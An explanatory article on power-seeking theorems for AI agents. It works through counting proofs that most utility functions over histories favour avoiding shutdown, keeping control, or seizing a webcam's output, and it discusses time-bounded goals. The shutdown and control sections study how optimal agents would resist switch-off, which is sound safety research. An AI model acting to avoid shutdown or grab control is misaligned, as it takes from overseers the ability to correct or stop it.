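# Power-seeking theorems for utilities over observation and action histories

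## States, histories and the claim that most goals favour keeping options open

Instrumental convergence is the tendency for the same intermediate steps to be useful for many different final goals. For example, having money and staying out of prison help both someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to fund a hospital. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 applied the idea to artificial intelligence. They argued that highly capable AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect their own existence and gather resources, because both help achieve nearly any goal. Critics including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador replied that this argument attributes human drives to machines that need not have them.

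*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in many environments, most goals of a certain kind make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. These goals assign a number to each state of the world. A goal can also assign a number to a whole course of events, and whether the result still holds for such goals is a separate mathematical question.

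### Agents, states and histories

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the environment enters a new state, and the agent receives an observation. The state is a description of the environment at one moment, complete enough to determine what can happen next and with what probability. The observation is the part of the state that the agent sees, which may be all of it or very little. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it could face. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the horizon is the number of steps in it.

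Suppose a robot is in a corridor with three positions: Left, Middle and Right. It starts in the Middle and can move left, move right or stay. If it moves into an end wall, it stays where it is. Its only sensor reads "wall" at either end and "open" in the middle, so the robot cannot tell the two ends apart from this reading alone. The horizon is three steps.

Suppose the robot moves left, pushes left again and then moves right. The state sequence for this episode is Left, Left, Middle. Its observation history, the full sequence of observations without the actions, is wall, wall, open. Its action-observation history, the full sequence of both, is left, wall; left, wall; right, open. The table compares this episode (A) with three others.

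| Episode | States | Observation history | Action-observation history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left, Left, Middle | wall, wall, open | left, wall; left, wall; right, open |
| B | Right, Right, Middle | wall, wall, open | right, wall; right, wall; left, open |
| C | Left, Left, Middle | wall, wall, open | left, wall; stay, wall; right, open |
| D | Left, Middle, Left | wall, open, wall | left, wall; right, open; left, wall |

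A utility function assigns higher numbers to better outcomes, and each of the three descriptions permits a different kind of utility. A state-based reward gives each state a number and values an episode by adding or averaging those numbers over the episode. If Left is worth 1 and the other positions 0, episodes A, C and D each total 2 and episode B totals 0. A history utility gives each complete history one number, which need not be a sum of per-step rewards. A utility over observation histories must give A, B and C the same value because their sensor readings match, but it can give D a different one. A utility over action-observation histories can give all four different values.

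These objectives differ in how many numbers can be set independently. A state-based reward for this corridor consists of three numbers. A utility over observation histories consists of eight, because the robot can bring about eight such histories. A utility over action-observation histories consists of 27, because the robot has 27 possible action sequences and each produces its own history.

Utilities over observation histories have more freedom in total, but they cannot make every distinction that state-based rewards can. The state-based reward separates A from B, and no utility over this robot's observations can do so. Conversely, a simple sum of state rewards cannot separate A from D, because they visit the same positions equally often, in a different order. If the sensor had shown the exact position, every state-based reward would have corresponded to some utility over observation histories.

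### What the 2021 theorem establishes

The 2021 paper uses the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards). The model has finitely many states and actions, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and the action. The agent sees the state in full. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over an unlimited future. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, from almost nothing near 0 to almost as much as present rewards near 1.

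The proof relies on symmetries of the environment, which Turner and colleagues introduce with a small example where the agent can go left or right. Going left leads to two states, and the agent can either stay in one particular state forever or alternate between the two. Going right leads to a similar pair, but there the agent can stay in either state. Each left state can be paired with a right state so that the agent can do on the right whatever it can do on the left, and can also stay in the state whose left counterpart it would have to leave. In the paper's terms, the right contains a copy of the left.

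If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards within each pair makes going right strictly better. Every reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, but some that favour the right have no partner that favours the left. "Most" in the theorem means that, among the ways of distributing a given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the other.

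Exact copies like this are hard to find in larger environments, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They have another result, with conditions that are easier to meet, for agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future. Only where such an agent ends up matters, because the rewards it collects on the way don't affect the long-run average. If the agent can reach several states in which it could remain for ever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in one of the others.

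Shutdown is a terminal state here, meaning that the agent can never leave it. A robot crossing a room may pause at a particular spot and move on, and the theorem implies only that it will tend not to stay there for good. Because it cannot move on from shutdown, it has to avoid shutdown altogether to end up anywhere else. The paper's example is Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. When one direction leads into a ghost, the other directions leave thousands of possible long-run outcomes open, so most reward functions over the game's states favour staying alive, though hardly any of those functions resemble the game's actual score.

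The result is narrower than the slogan "most goals lead to power-seeking". It applies only to exactly optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments with rewards defined on states, and it requires the symmetries.

### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This reading has a long history in philosophy, though in ordinary speech the word often means influence over other people. For a given reward function, the optimal value of a state is the total discounted reward that the best policy can collect from there, which measures how well the agent could do at that one goal. Averaging this value over many reward functions measures how well placed the agent is to achieve goals in general.

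The plain average has two defects. It counts the reward of the state the agent already occupies, over which it has no control, and it grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 1. The formal definition removes both. For a state $s$, a discount rate $\gamma$ and a probability distribution over reward functions $R$,

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big],$$

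where $V^*_R$ is the optimal value under $R$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over the distribution.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent collects the same reward forever, so the state's power is the average draw, 1/2. If the agent can settle in either of two states, it chooses the better one, so the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two uniform draws. The left-hand region of the fork falls in between. There the agent can stay in one state but can visit the other only every second step. The power of the state where it can stay is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls towards 7/12 as the discount rate γ nears 1. One action is power-seeking compared with another when it leads, on average, to states with higher power.

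A state's power depends on the distribution over reward functions. If a single reward function is under consideration and it rewards only the dead end, the dead end has the most power. The theorem therefore concerns most reassignments of the rewards rather than one favoured distribution. High power also does not guarantee that most reward functions favour a state, because power is a mean and a few reward functions with a great deal to gain can raise it. The paper's appendix contains an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. The theorems link power and optimality only in environments with the right structure.

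The definition does not refer to other agents, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking in their sense takes power away from others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) places the usual convergent goals under the same broad idea, treating resources, information and better cognition as ways to increase an agent's power to achieve its goals.

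### Why histories change the question

Rewards on states leave out a lot. A robot with a camera never sees the full state of the world. Many goals also concern how things come about, such as keeping a promise or delivering a parcel without opening it, and the final state may not show whether that happened. One could fix this by including the whole past in each state, but then no state would ever recur, and the reward would really be a utility on histories.

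This freedom has a drawback, which emerged in a debate over coherence arguments. These arguments start with preferences that guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to exchange tea for coffee, another to exchange coffee for juice, and a third to exchange juice for tea. After three trades it has its original tea and is three pence poorer. According to these arguments, an agent that avoids every such trap must choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. That conclusion does not by itself show that a very capable AI will pursue goals out in the world, and so protect itself and gather resources.

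Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the 2021 paper, objected to that inference in 2018. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to him, restates his starting point that any behaviour, even that of a creature that only twitches, maximises expected utility for some utility function. If a utility function assigns 1 to doing exactly what the agent does in each situation and 0 to doing anything else, the agent is a perfect maximiser. The tea-trader also counts as coherent under a utility function that ranks histories with a full circle of trades above all others.

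In the corridor, suppose a random number generator drives the motors and the robot happens to move left, right and left. A utility over action-observation histories can give that one history 1 and the other 26 histories 0, which makes the jitter uniquely optimal. Over observation histories the recipe is a little blunter. The readings wall, open, wall can come from four different sequences of actions, and all four tie for best. State-based rewards resist much more. Under a simple sum, shuttling between Left and Middle is optimal only if the two are worth the same, because otherwise the robot does better to spend more time at the better one. (A reward that is equal everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, but only by making all of them tie.)

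Turner made a similar remark about people in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. He said that humanity trivially maximises the objective that assigns 1 to the actual history of the universe and 0 to every other history, but he did not think this made objective maximisation a good description of human beings.

Shah's point is that every behaviour maximises at least one utility function. This is compatible with the 2021 theorem, which is about what most utility functions favour, since the utility functions that reward twitching might be a tiny minority. But if a utility function can be constructed to reward any sequence of actions, utility functions could instead be spread evenly over all behaviours, and a claim about most of them would then predict nothing. Deciding between these possibilities requires counting how many utility functions favour each behaviour. Turner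 did this and found a strong tendency to favour keeping options open when utility ranges over observation histories. When it ranges over action-observation histories in a deterministic environment, he found that equally many utility functions favour each action, so there is no such tendency.

### The order of the work

Turner's power-seeking paper grew out of his earlier work on side effects. In that work he had penalised agents for changing their ability to achieve other, randomly generated goals, and found that this also protected things people cared about. He told AXRP that he couldn't formally explain this at the time and wrote the paper partly to find an explanation. A first version appeared in December 2019, and the NeurIPS machine-learning conference published the paper in 2021.

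Before the conference, Turner argued in an August 2021 blog post that the theorems had never depended on Markov decision processes. He wrote that they apply whenever an agent maximises expected utility by choosing among finitely many lotteries over outcomes. He worked out the basics in a half-hour conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. The post contains the results for both kinds of history. In a January 2022 post, he considered the objection that nobody can specify a separate number for every outcome, and examined what happens when utility depends only on certain features.

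Turner (2022) collected the formal papers in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, and pointed to the blog posts as a supplement. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) then dropped the assumption of optimal choice in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, arguing that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents may not come close to maximising reward.

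## Counting the permuted versions of a utility function

Turner's results for both kinds of history rest on one counting argument. Turner and Tadepalli introduce it with a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in only three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. Going left leads to the ghost, while going right lets him choose between the two fruits later. Pac-Man heads for the ending with the highest utility.

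### Three outcomes and six utility functions

Suppose a utility function gives death 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, or (10, 5, 0) for short. Under this function, Pac-Man should go left and die. There are six ways to assign the same three numbers to these outcomes.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | left |
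| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | right |

Four of the six functions make it best to go right and stay alive. The other two give death the highest number, and exchanging that number with a fruit's makes that fruit best. Starting from (10, 5, 0), exchanging death's number with the cherry's gives (5, 10, 0), and exchanging it with the apple's gives (0, 5, 10). The same two exchanges turn (10, 0, 5) into (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10). All four results are different, so for each function that makes death best, two make survival best.

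The count does not depend on death being bad. Four of the six functions also favour avoiding the cherry, and four favour avoiding the apple. Death differs from the fruits only because one passage leads to it alone. If the left-hand passage led only to the cherry and the right-hand passage led to death or the apple, four of the six functions would still favour going right, and two of those four would favour death.

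The size of the numbers doesn't matter either. The versions of (1000, 1, 0) split in the same way, because only the ranking of the numbers determines which ending is best. The count measures how often an option is best, but not by how much.

### Orbits, swaps and copies

The six functions in the table form the orbit of (10, 5, 0), which is the set of all its permuted versions. Permuting any of the six gives the same set, so every utility function belongs to exactly one orbit. If there are $d$ outcomes and all their utilities differ, the orbit has $d! = d \times (d-1) \times \dots \times 1$ members, which is 24 for four outcomes and more than 3.6 million for ten. Repeated utilities make the orbit smaller, so (10, 0, 0) has only three permuted versions.

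Listing whole orbits soon becomes impractical, so the general argument uses involutions, which are permutations that restore the original arrangement when applied twice. An involution swaps some outcomes in pairs and leaves the rest alone. For example, swapping death and the cherry is an involution. Moving death's utility to the cherry, the cherry's to the apple and the apple's to death is not, because it must be applied three times to restore the original arrangement.

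Let $A$ be the set of outcomes reachable after one action, and $B$ the set reachable after another. $B$ contains a copy of $A$ if some involution maps $A$ onto a subset of $B$. It contains $n$ copies of $A$ if there are $n$ such involutions, each of which leaves the other copies fixed. In the Pac-Man game, $A$ is death and $B$ is the cherry and the apple, so $B$ contains two copies of $A$. If the left-hand passage led to two different deaths and the right-hand passage to six fruits, the two deaths could be swapped with the first two fruits, the next two or the last two, so $B$ would contain three copies of $A$.

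### The bound and its proof

The 2021 theorem covers the case of a single copy, and Turner and colleagues left open whether a million such symmetries would guarantee a stronger tendency than one. Turner and Tadepalli showed a year later that more copies do strengthen it. If $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, then for every utility function $u$,

$$\#\{v\in\text{orbit}(u): v \text{ strictly favours } B\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{v\in\text{orbit}(u): v \text{ strictly favours } A\}.$$

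A version strictly favours $B$ when $B$ contains a best available option and $A$ does not. It weakly favours $B$ whenever it does not strictly favour $A$.

At least $n/(n+1)$ of every orbit therefore weakly favours $B$. If $k$ versions strictly favour $A$, then at least $nk$ strictly favour $B$, so the $k$ versions make up at most $k/(k+nk) = 1/(n+1)$ of the orbit. Any versions that favour neither set lower this fraction.

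For Pac-Man, $n$ is 2 and the bound is 2/3. Turner and Tadepalli also return to the small environment of the 2021 paper, where one of three directions leads to a dead end and the other two contain three states in total where the agent can stay for ever. The guaranteed share of reward functions that favour avoiding the dead end therefore rises from a half to three quarters. They suggest that in the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps only one state-based reward function in a million makes it optimal to die at once.

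The proof generalises the exchange of death for a fruit. If a version strictly favours $A$, the first swap moves the numbers on $A$ to the first copy inside $B$, and the numbers on that copy to $A$. The highest number now lies in $B$ and $A$ holds only lower numbers, so the new version strictly favours $B$. The other swaps have the same effect, so each version that favours $A$ leads to $n$ versions that favour $B$.

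We still need to show that the count includes no version twice. Repeating a swap undoes it, so a single swap cannot turn two different versions into the same one.

Two different swaps cannot produce the same version either. Suppose that a version $w$ came from $u$ by the first swap and from $v$ by the second, where both $u$ and $v$ favour $A$. Undoing the first swap returns the numbers on the first copy to $A$ and leaves the second copy alone. Since $A$ beats the second copy under $u$, the first copy must have a higher best number than the second under $w$. But undoing the second swap shows in the same way that the second copy must have the higher best number, which is a contradiction. Every version that favours $A$ therefore has $n$ partners of its own.

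The bound can fail without this last step. Turner and Tadepalli show this with an artificial decision rule. With the numbers from the table, their rule picks death under (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), and a fruit under the other three versions. Swapping death with either fruit still turns every version that leads to death into one that leads to a fruit. But both swaps produce the same three fruit versions, so the split is three against three instead of two against four. An agent that picks the ending with the highest number cannot behave like this.

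### What the swaps must preserve

Each swap must also leave the set of available options unchanged. This condition holds in the three-ending game because both swaps only exchange endings that Pac-Man can already reach. The condition can fail when an option is a gamble.

Suppose Pac-Man can choose death, the cherry, or a coin toss between the cherry and the apple, but cannot choose the apple outright. Death and the cherry are one outcome each, but this does not guarantee that they are best equally often, because exchanging them would turn the coin toss into one between death and the apple, which Pac-Man cannot choose.

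With the numbers 10, 6 and 0, death is the best option in three of the six versions, the cherry in two and the coin toss in one. The difference arises when the apple is worth 10. If death is then worth 6, it beats the coin toss, whose expected utility is 5. If the cherry is worth 6 instead, the coin toss is worth 8 and beats the cherry. The coin toss takes a version away from the cherry and none from death. (Chance can also produce lotteries that no swap can match with one another.)

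The permuted versions must also belong to the class of utility functions being considered. If that class contains only functions that rank death highest, just two of the six versions remain, and both favour death. Both swaps produce functions outside the class, so the theorem does not apply. Restricting the class can therefore strengthen, weaken or remove the tendency, depending on which versions the restriction excludes.

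### The exact share when outcomes are certain

The fraction $n/(n+1)$ is only a lower bound, and $n$ counts only whole copies. Suppose one action leaves two endings reachable and another leaves five. The larger set contains two full copies of the smaller one, with one ending left over, so the guaranteed share is 2/3. Turner and Tadepalli also round down when they analyse Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores the rooms of a temple. They divide the number of final screens that require leaving the first room by the number that do not, and drop the remainder.

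When outcomes are certain, a direct count gives the exact share. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ have no outcome in common and that all utilities differ. In each version, exactly one of the outcomes in $A$ and $B$ has the highest number among them. Exchanging any two of these outcomes pairs the versions where the first is best with the versions where the second is best. Each outcome is therefore best in equally many versions, and the share of the orbit that favours $B$ over $A$ is exactly

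$$\frac{N_B}{N_A+N_B},$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of outcomes reachable after the two actions. With two endings against five, the share is 5/7, or about 71%. When $A$ contains only one outcome, the exact share and the lower bound coincide. Turner and Tadepalli give a similar rule of thumb for decisions based on the reward of outcomes: a proportionally larger set of outcomes creates a proportionally stronger tendency.

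Only reachable outcomes affect the share of versions that favour survival. Suppose the utility function also assigns a number to an orange that does not occur in this maze. The orbit grows from 6 to 24 versions. Death is the best reachable ending in 8 of them and a fruit is the best in 16, so the share that favours survival is still 2/3.

If there were a third action with its own outcomes, it would be optimal under some of the permuted versions. Among the rest, the ratio of versions that make $B$ optimal to versions that make $A$ optimal would still be $N_B$ to $N_A$.

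The share of utility functions that favour survival depends on which outcomes the functions can distinguish. If an on-screen clock can show any of ten times when the game ends, and Pac-Man can control which one, there are ten ways to die and twenty ways to eat a fruit, so the share is still 2/3. But if the functions distinguish ten ways of dying and only one way of eating each fruit, the share falls to 2/12, or 1/6, and most of them favour dying.

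Ties below the highest utility make no difference. The function (10, 0, 0) has three versions, of which one favours death and two favour survival, as before. Ties for the highest utility change the result. The function (10, 10, 0) also has three versions, but only one strictly favours survival. The other two rank death equal with a fruit, so all three favour survival at least weakly.

Suppose there are two endings on the left and four on the right, and two of the six share the highest number. There are 15 ways to place the two winners:

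- Both are on the right in six cases.
- Both are on the left in one case.
- One is on each side in eight cases.

Among the versions with a strict preference, the ratio in favor of going right is now six to one rather than two to one. But more than half of the versions in the orbit are indifferent between the directions. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number has only one version, which is indifferent between all outcomes. Pass-or-fail goals produce many ties because many outcomes satisfy them equally well.

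Outcomes that both actions can reach also create indifference. If Pac-Man could get to the cherry by either route, the two functions that rank the cherry highest would favour neither direction, while two of the other four would favour left and two would favour right. The formal definition of a copy also allows a set to contain any number of copies of itself, because the permutation that moves nothing maps the set to itself. The bound then holds trivially, since no version of the utility function can strictly favour a set over itself.

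### Outcomes need not be states

This argument requires only a finite list of outcomes, a number for each and an agent that picks the best option, and Turner and Tadepalli relax even the last requirement. It doesn't refer to time, states or transitions between states. Turner and Tadepalli note that an outcome could be a visit to a state, a whole trajectory or the receipt of a physical item. A complete history of observations can also be an outcome, whether or not the agent sees the full state of the world. The list of histories is finite if the horizon is finite and each step has finitely many possible actions and observations.

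The 2021 theorem needed stricter symmetries because it used rewards over states. A policy usually visits many states, and its value depends on how much discounted time it spends in each. An option is therefore a pattern of visits, such as half the time in one state and half in another. A single swap of states has to map the whole pattern of every option in one set to a pattern in the other set.

Matching options is much easier when utility is assigned to complete histories and the environment is deterministic. Each policy then produces exactly one history, and a permutation can swap any two histories. If the two actions lead to separate sets of histories, the larger set always contains a copy of the smaller one, so we can count the histories on each side instead of searching for symmetries in the environment. For an agent that alters the pixels of an image, for example, we count the sequences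 of images it can still produce after each first action, or the sequences of actions and images if utility depends on both.

### Counts are not yet probabilities

The theorem has the form "for every utility function, most permuted versions favour $B$". It does not supply a distribution over utility functions, so it does not imply that a utility function will probably favour $B$. Turner and colleagues compare the count to an election in which each member of the orbit has one vote. They add that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

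The corresponding probability has its own definition. Let $C$ be the set of all available options and $\mathcal D$ a distribution over utility functions. The optimality probability of $A$ is

$$p_{\mathcal D}(A\ge C)=\Pr_{u\sim\mathcal D}\Big(\max_{a\in A}\mathbb{E}_a[u]\;\ge\;\max_{c\in C}\mathbb{E}_c[u]\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_a[u]$ is the expected utility of option $a$. For a certain outcome, this is simply the outcome's utility. The optimality probability is thus the chance that a utility function drawn from $\mathcal D$ makes some option in $A$ optimal.

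Suppose a designer uses (10, 5, 0) with probability 90% and each of the other five versions with probability 2%. Death then has an optimality probability of 92% and survival only 8%, even though four of the six versions favour survival. The theorem also covers distributions, but it again guarantees the result only for most permuted versions. This designer's distribution has six permuted versions, one for each function that could receive the 90%. Survival has an optimality probability of 96% under four of them. Death has an optimality probability of 92% under the other two, which include the designer's actual distribution.

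The count does yield a probability when permuting the outcomes leaves the distribution over utility functions unchanged. The orbit of the distribution then has only one member, so whatever holds for most of the orbit must hold for that member. Turner and colleagues point out that this happens when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. For any list of outcomes, if the distribution is unchanged by permutations and ties have probability zero, every order of the utilities is equally likely. The probability that the best outcome in $B$ beats the best in $A$ is then exactly $N_B/(N_A+N_B)$. If Pac-Man's three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that he should stay alive is 2/3.

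For other distributions, the count determines how uneven the weighting has to be to reverse the result. In the Pac-Man game, death is more likely than survival to be optimal only if the versions that favour death are, on average, more than twice as probable as those that favour survival. In general, this factor has to exceed $N_B/N_A$. If survival leaves a million outcomes reachable and death leaves one, the versions that favour death have to be over a million times as probable on average. Deliberately choosing a goal could easily produce such a weighting, and a distribution that gives more weight to simpler utility functions might too.

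In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the 2021 theorem's permutations of reward functions do not directly answer the relevant question, which is what will happen given the choices human designers make. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suggest that it may be hard to find versions that do not reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad accepts that this might be so, but points out that it needs a separate argument.

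## Utilities over observation histories

Turner's example makes it easy to count the observation histories that each action leaves reachable. An agent views an $n \times n$ pixel black-and-white image through a webcam. At each step it chooses one pixel to flip, then observes the new image.

If the agent flips pixel 1 first, none of its later actions changes the image, which Turner calls dying. If it flips any other pixel first, it can keep flipping pixels normally until the episode ends, and flipping pixel 1 later is harmless. The question is for how many of the permuted versions of a utility function it is better to flip pixel 2 first than to flip pixel 1 first.

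### A two-by-two image and three steps

In this example, an image has four pixels and an episode has three steps. Four digits represent the image, with 0 for white and 1 for black. The image starts as 0000.

If the agent flips pixel 1 first, the image becomes 1000 and stays that way. The agent still has 16 ways to choose its second and third actions, but all of them produce the same observation history: 1000, 1000, 1000.

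If the agent flips pixel 2 first, the first image is 0100 and the rest depends on what it does next.

| Second flip | Second image | Third image, if the third flip is pixel 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 1100 | 0100, 1000, 1110, 1101 |
| Pixel 2 | 0000 | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 |
| Pixel 3 | 0110 | 1110, 0010, 0100, 0111 |
| Pixel 4 | 0101 | 1101, 0001, 0111, 0100 |

No two of these 16 histories agree at every step, but several end in the same image, so a utility function of the final image alone could distinguish only seven of them.

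The comparison is therefore between one history and 16, so at least 16/17 (about 94%) of every orbit weakly favours survival. If all the utilities differ, the share is exactly 16/17.

Flipping pixel 3 or pixel 4 first also leaves 16 histories, so the agent can bring about 49 histories in total, and 48 of them require it to survive the first step. Four pixels can form 16 images, so the utility function assigns a number to each of the 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 sequences of three images. The 4,047 sequences that the agent cannot produce do not affect the shares.

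Some simple goals show what the two groups contain:

- If the agent gets 1 for having pixel 3 black in the last image and 0 otherwise, it has to survive, because the frozen image has pixel 3 white.
- If it gets 1 for keeping pixel 1 black in all three images, it has to die, because no other first move turns pixel 1 black in time.
- If it gets 1 for never letting pixel 3 turn black, it can succeed either way and is indifferent.

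"Death" in this environment means only that the agent can no longer influence the images it observes. Its utility still depends on those images and may be high. If flipping pixel 1 started an animation that the agent could not alter, the agent would still be dead, because only one history would be possible even though the images kept changing. A robot that can move freely but whose camera shows a blank screen whatever it does also counts as dead, just as a switched-off robot does.

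The versions that favour survival have very little else in common. After the agent flips pixel 2, each of the four possible second flips leaves four histories reachable, so none is favoured over the others. The tendency applies only to the one choice in this environment that affects how much the agent can do later.

### The published case

For an image with $n \times n$ pixels and an episode of $T$ steps, the agent has $T-1$ free choices after its first move, and each has $n^2$ options. Different flips always produce different images, so different sequences of flips never produce the same history. The share of every orbit that weakly favours flipping pixel 2 over flipping pixel 1 is therefore at least

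$$\frac{(n^2)^{T-1}}{(n^2)^{T-1}+1}.$$

Turner's own figures are $n = 100$ and $T = 50$. The image has 10,000 pixels, and the agent has 49 choices left after the first, so it can still reach $10{,}000^{49} = 10^{196}$ histories if it survives and, as before, only one if it dies.

Turner estimates that two atoms picked at random from the universe are about $10^{117}$ times more likely to be the same atom than a utility function is to favour death over flipping pixel 2. This assumes that all permuted versions of a utility function are equally likely.

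The number is so large because a history records every image the agent has seen, in order, so different sequences of flips produce different histories. An agent that flips a pixel and then flips it back returns to the same image, but its history is now longer and includes both flips. Each extra step multiplies the number of reachable histories by 10,000, even if the agent returns to images it has already seen.

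### Partial loss of control

The same count applies to losses of control less extreme than death. Suppose there are four pixels and three steps, and flipping pixel 1 first leaves the agent alive but able to flip only pixels 1 and 2 from then on. The agent can bring about 2 × 2 = 4 histories if it flips pixel 1 first, and 4 × 4 = 16 if it flips pixel 2 first. The ratio is four to one, so 80% of the versions favour keeping full control if all utilities differ.

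In Turner's version of this case, with 10,000 pixels and 50 steps, the restricted agent can still bring about $2^{49}$ histories, or about 560 trillion, but this is tiny compared with $10^{196}$. Turner puts the ratio at $10^{182}$ or more because he rounds $2^{49}$ down to $10^{14}$ before dividing. Without that rounding, the ratio is about $1.8 \times 10^{181}$, which supports the same conclusion.

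In general, if one first move leaves $k$ pixels flippable and another leaves $m$, the ratio of histories is

$$\left(\frac{m}{k}\right)^{T-1}.$$

How much a small difference in control matters therefore depends on how long it lasts and on its proportional size. Losing one pixel out of four gives a ratio of 16 to 9 over three steps, so 64% of versions favour keeping the pixel. Over 50 steps, the ratio is about 1.3 million to one. But losing one pixel out of 10,000 for 50 steps gives a ratio of only about 1.005, so 50.1% of versions favour keeping it. Losing half of the 10,000 pixels for the same 50 steps gives a ratio of $2^{49}$.

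The ratio also depends on when the loss occurs. If the first move disables only the last flip, the agent loses a single factor, so the ratio is four to one for the small image and 10,000 to one for the large one, however long the episode is.

The formula also applies when an action gives the agent more options. Suppose the four-pixel agent's first move can give it direct control of the webcam's output, letting it display any of the 16 possible images at each later step instead of changing one pixel at a time. Over the remaining two steps it can produce 16 × 16 = 256 histories, compared with 16 after an ordinary first move. The ratio is 16 to one, the same as for survival over death. These utility functions depend only on the webcam's output, so most of them favour taking control of it when that is the quickest way to a wider range of images, whether or not the agent gains any influence over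 the scene in front of the webcam.

### How far ahead utility reaches

All these ratios assume that utility can depend on every image up to the end of the episode, but many goals have a deadline. If utility depends only on the first $h$ images, and we permute utilities among sequences of that length, two histories that differ only after step $h$ count as the same outcome. In the two-by-two environment, death then leaves one distinguishable history and flipping pixel 2 leaves $4^{h-1}$.

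| Last step that affects utility | Histories after flipping pixel 1 | Histories after flipping pixel 2 | Share favouring pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 16 | 94.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 256 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 1 | 262,144 | 99.9996% |

(The shares assume that all the utilities differ.)

With $h = 1$, only the first image affects utility. The agent chooses whichever of 1000 and 0100 has the higher utility, regardless of whether it can still act afterwards. It dies in half of the versions and survives in the other half. The same goal in a longer episode gives the same result, because the result depends on how many steps affect utility, not how many steps the agent could live through.

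The ratio also depends on when the agent faces the fatal choice. If the choice comes at step $t$, the ratio is $4^{h-t}$ to one for any $t$ up to the deadline $h$. With a deadline at step 10, the ratio is 262,144 to one at step 1, four to one at step 9, and one to one at step 10. After step 10, death makes no difference to utility under any version of the utility function.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, famously argues that a robot with a harmless task would resist being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. David Dalrymple (davidad) replied in a 2022 post on time-bounded goals, *You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow*. If a robot's goal concerns only what happens today, being switched off tomorrow doesn't affect whether it achieves that goal.

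A time limit removes an agent's reason to resist a shutdown that comes after the deadline, but the agent still has a reason to prevent an interruption during the task. Even with a deadline at step 2, the count gives a ratio of four to one against dying at step 1, or 10,000 to one with the 100-by-100 image. Steps can also be very short. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 600 steps in a minute, so a task that seems brief to its owner may still leave an enormous number of histories open.

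The deadline also has to be strict. A short-sounding task like "Fetch the coffee as soon as possible" has no last step that matters, because late coffee is still better than none. If the first attempt fails, the robot can still use tomorrow to try again. A goal that puts even a tiny value on later images also has no strict deadline. Whenever two actions are equally good up to the supposed deadline, the robot chooses between them based on the later images.

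A robot might also keep checking that it had fetched the right coffee. If its utility function depends only on the first $h$ observations, checking after the deadline can't increase its utility, because nothing it learns then can change what it observed earlier. Later checks could matter if its goal were instead to be as certain as possible that the coffee arrived on time, because new evidence could change how certain it was.

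After step $h$, the agent is indifferent to shutdown, so it has no reason either to resist being switched off or to switch itself off. Anything it started to meet its deadline may continue. Someone who wants it to switch itself off must include that in the goal or build it into the machine separately.

### Chess programs with random evaluations

Chess programmers saw a related effect in experiments long before Turner's work. A traditional chess program uses a procedure called minimax. It looks ahead a fixed number of plies (single moves by one player) and scores each position it reaches at that depth, usually with a formula that counts pieces and rates their placement. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own moves and that its opponent will choose the lowest.

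Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the formula with random numbers, which contain no information about chess. With a search of one ply, the program played at random, but its strength rose rapidly as they increased the depth of the search.

The experiment needed a control because a deeper search also finds more checkmates, which are scored correctly rather than at random. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values*, Beal and Smith gave the opponent a search of the same depth. It recognised wins, losses and draws equally well, but scored every unfinished position as zero and broke ties between moves at random, so the players differed only in the first program's random scores. Beal and Smith stopped any game that reached 200 moves and awarded it to the side with more material, though this was rare.

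According to the wiki, a program searching five plies won all 100 games against a random player, but the wording leaves unclear whether the winner used random scores or zeros. A second experiment gave clearer results. Both programs counted material, and one added a random number worth less than a pawn. At five plies, the program with the random number scored 63% against the other. It scored 97% when both programs also followed sequences of captures to their end before counting material, to avoid counting in the middle of an exchange.

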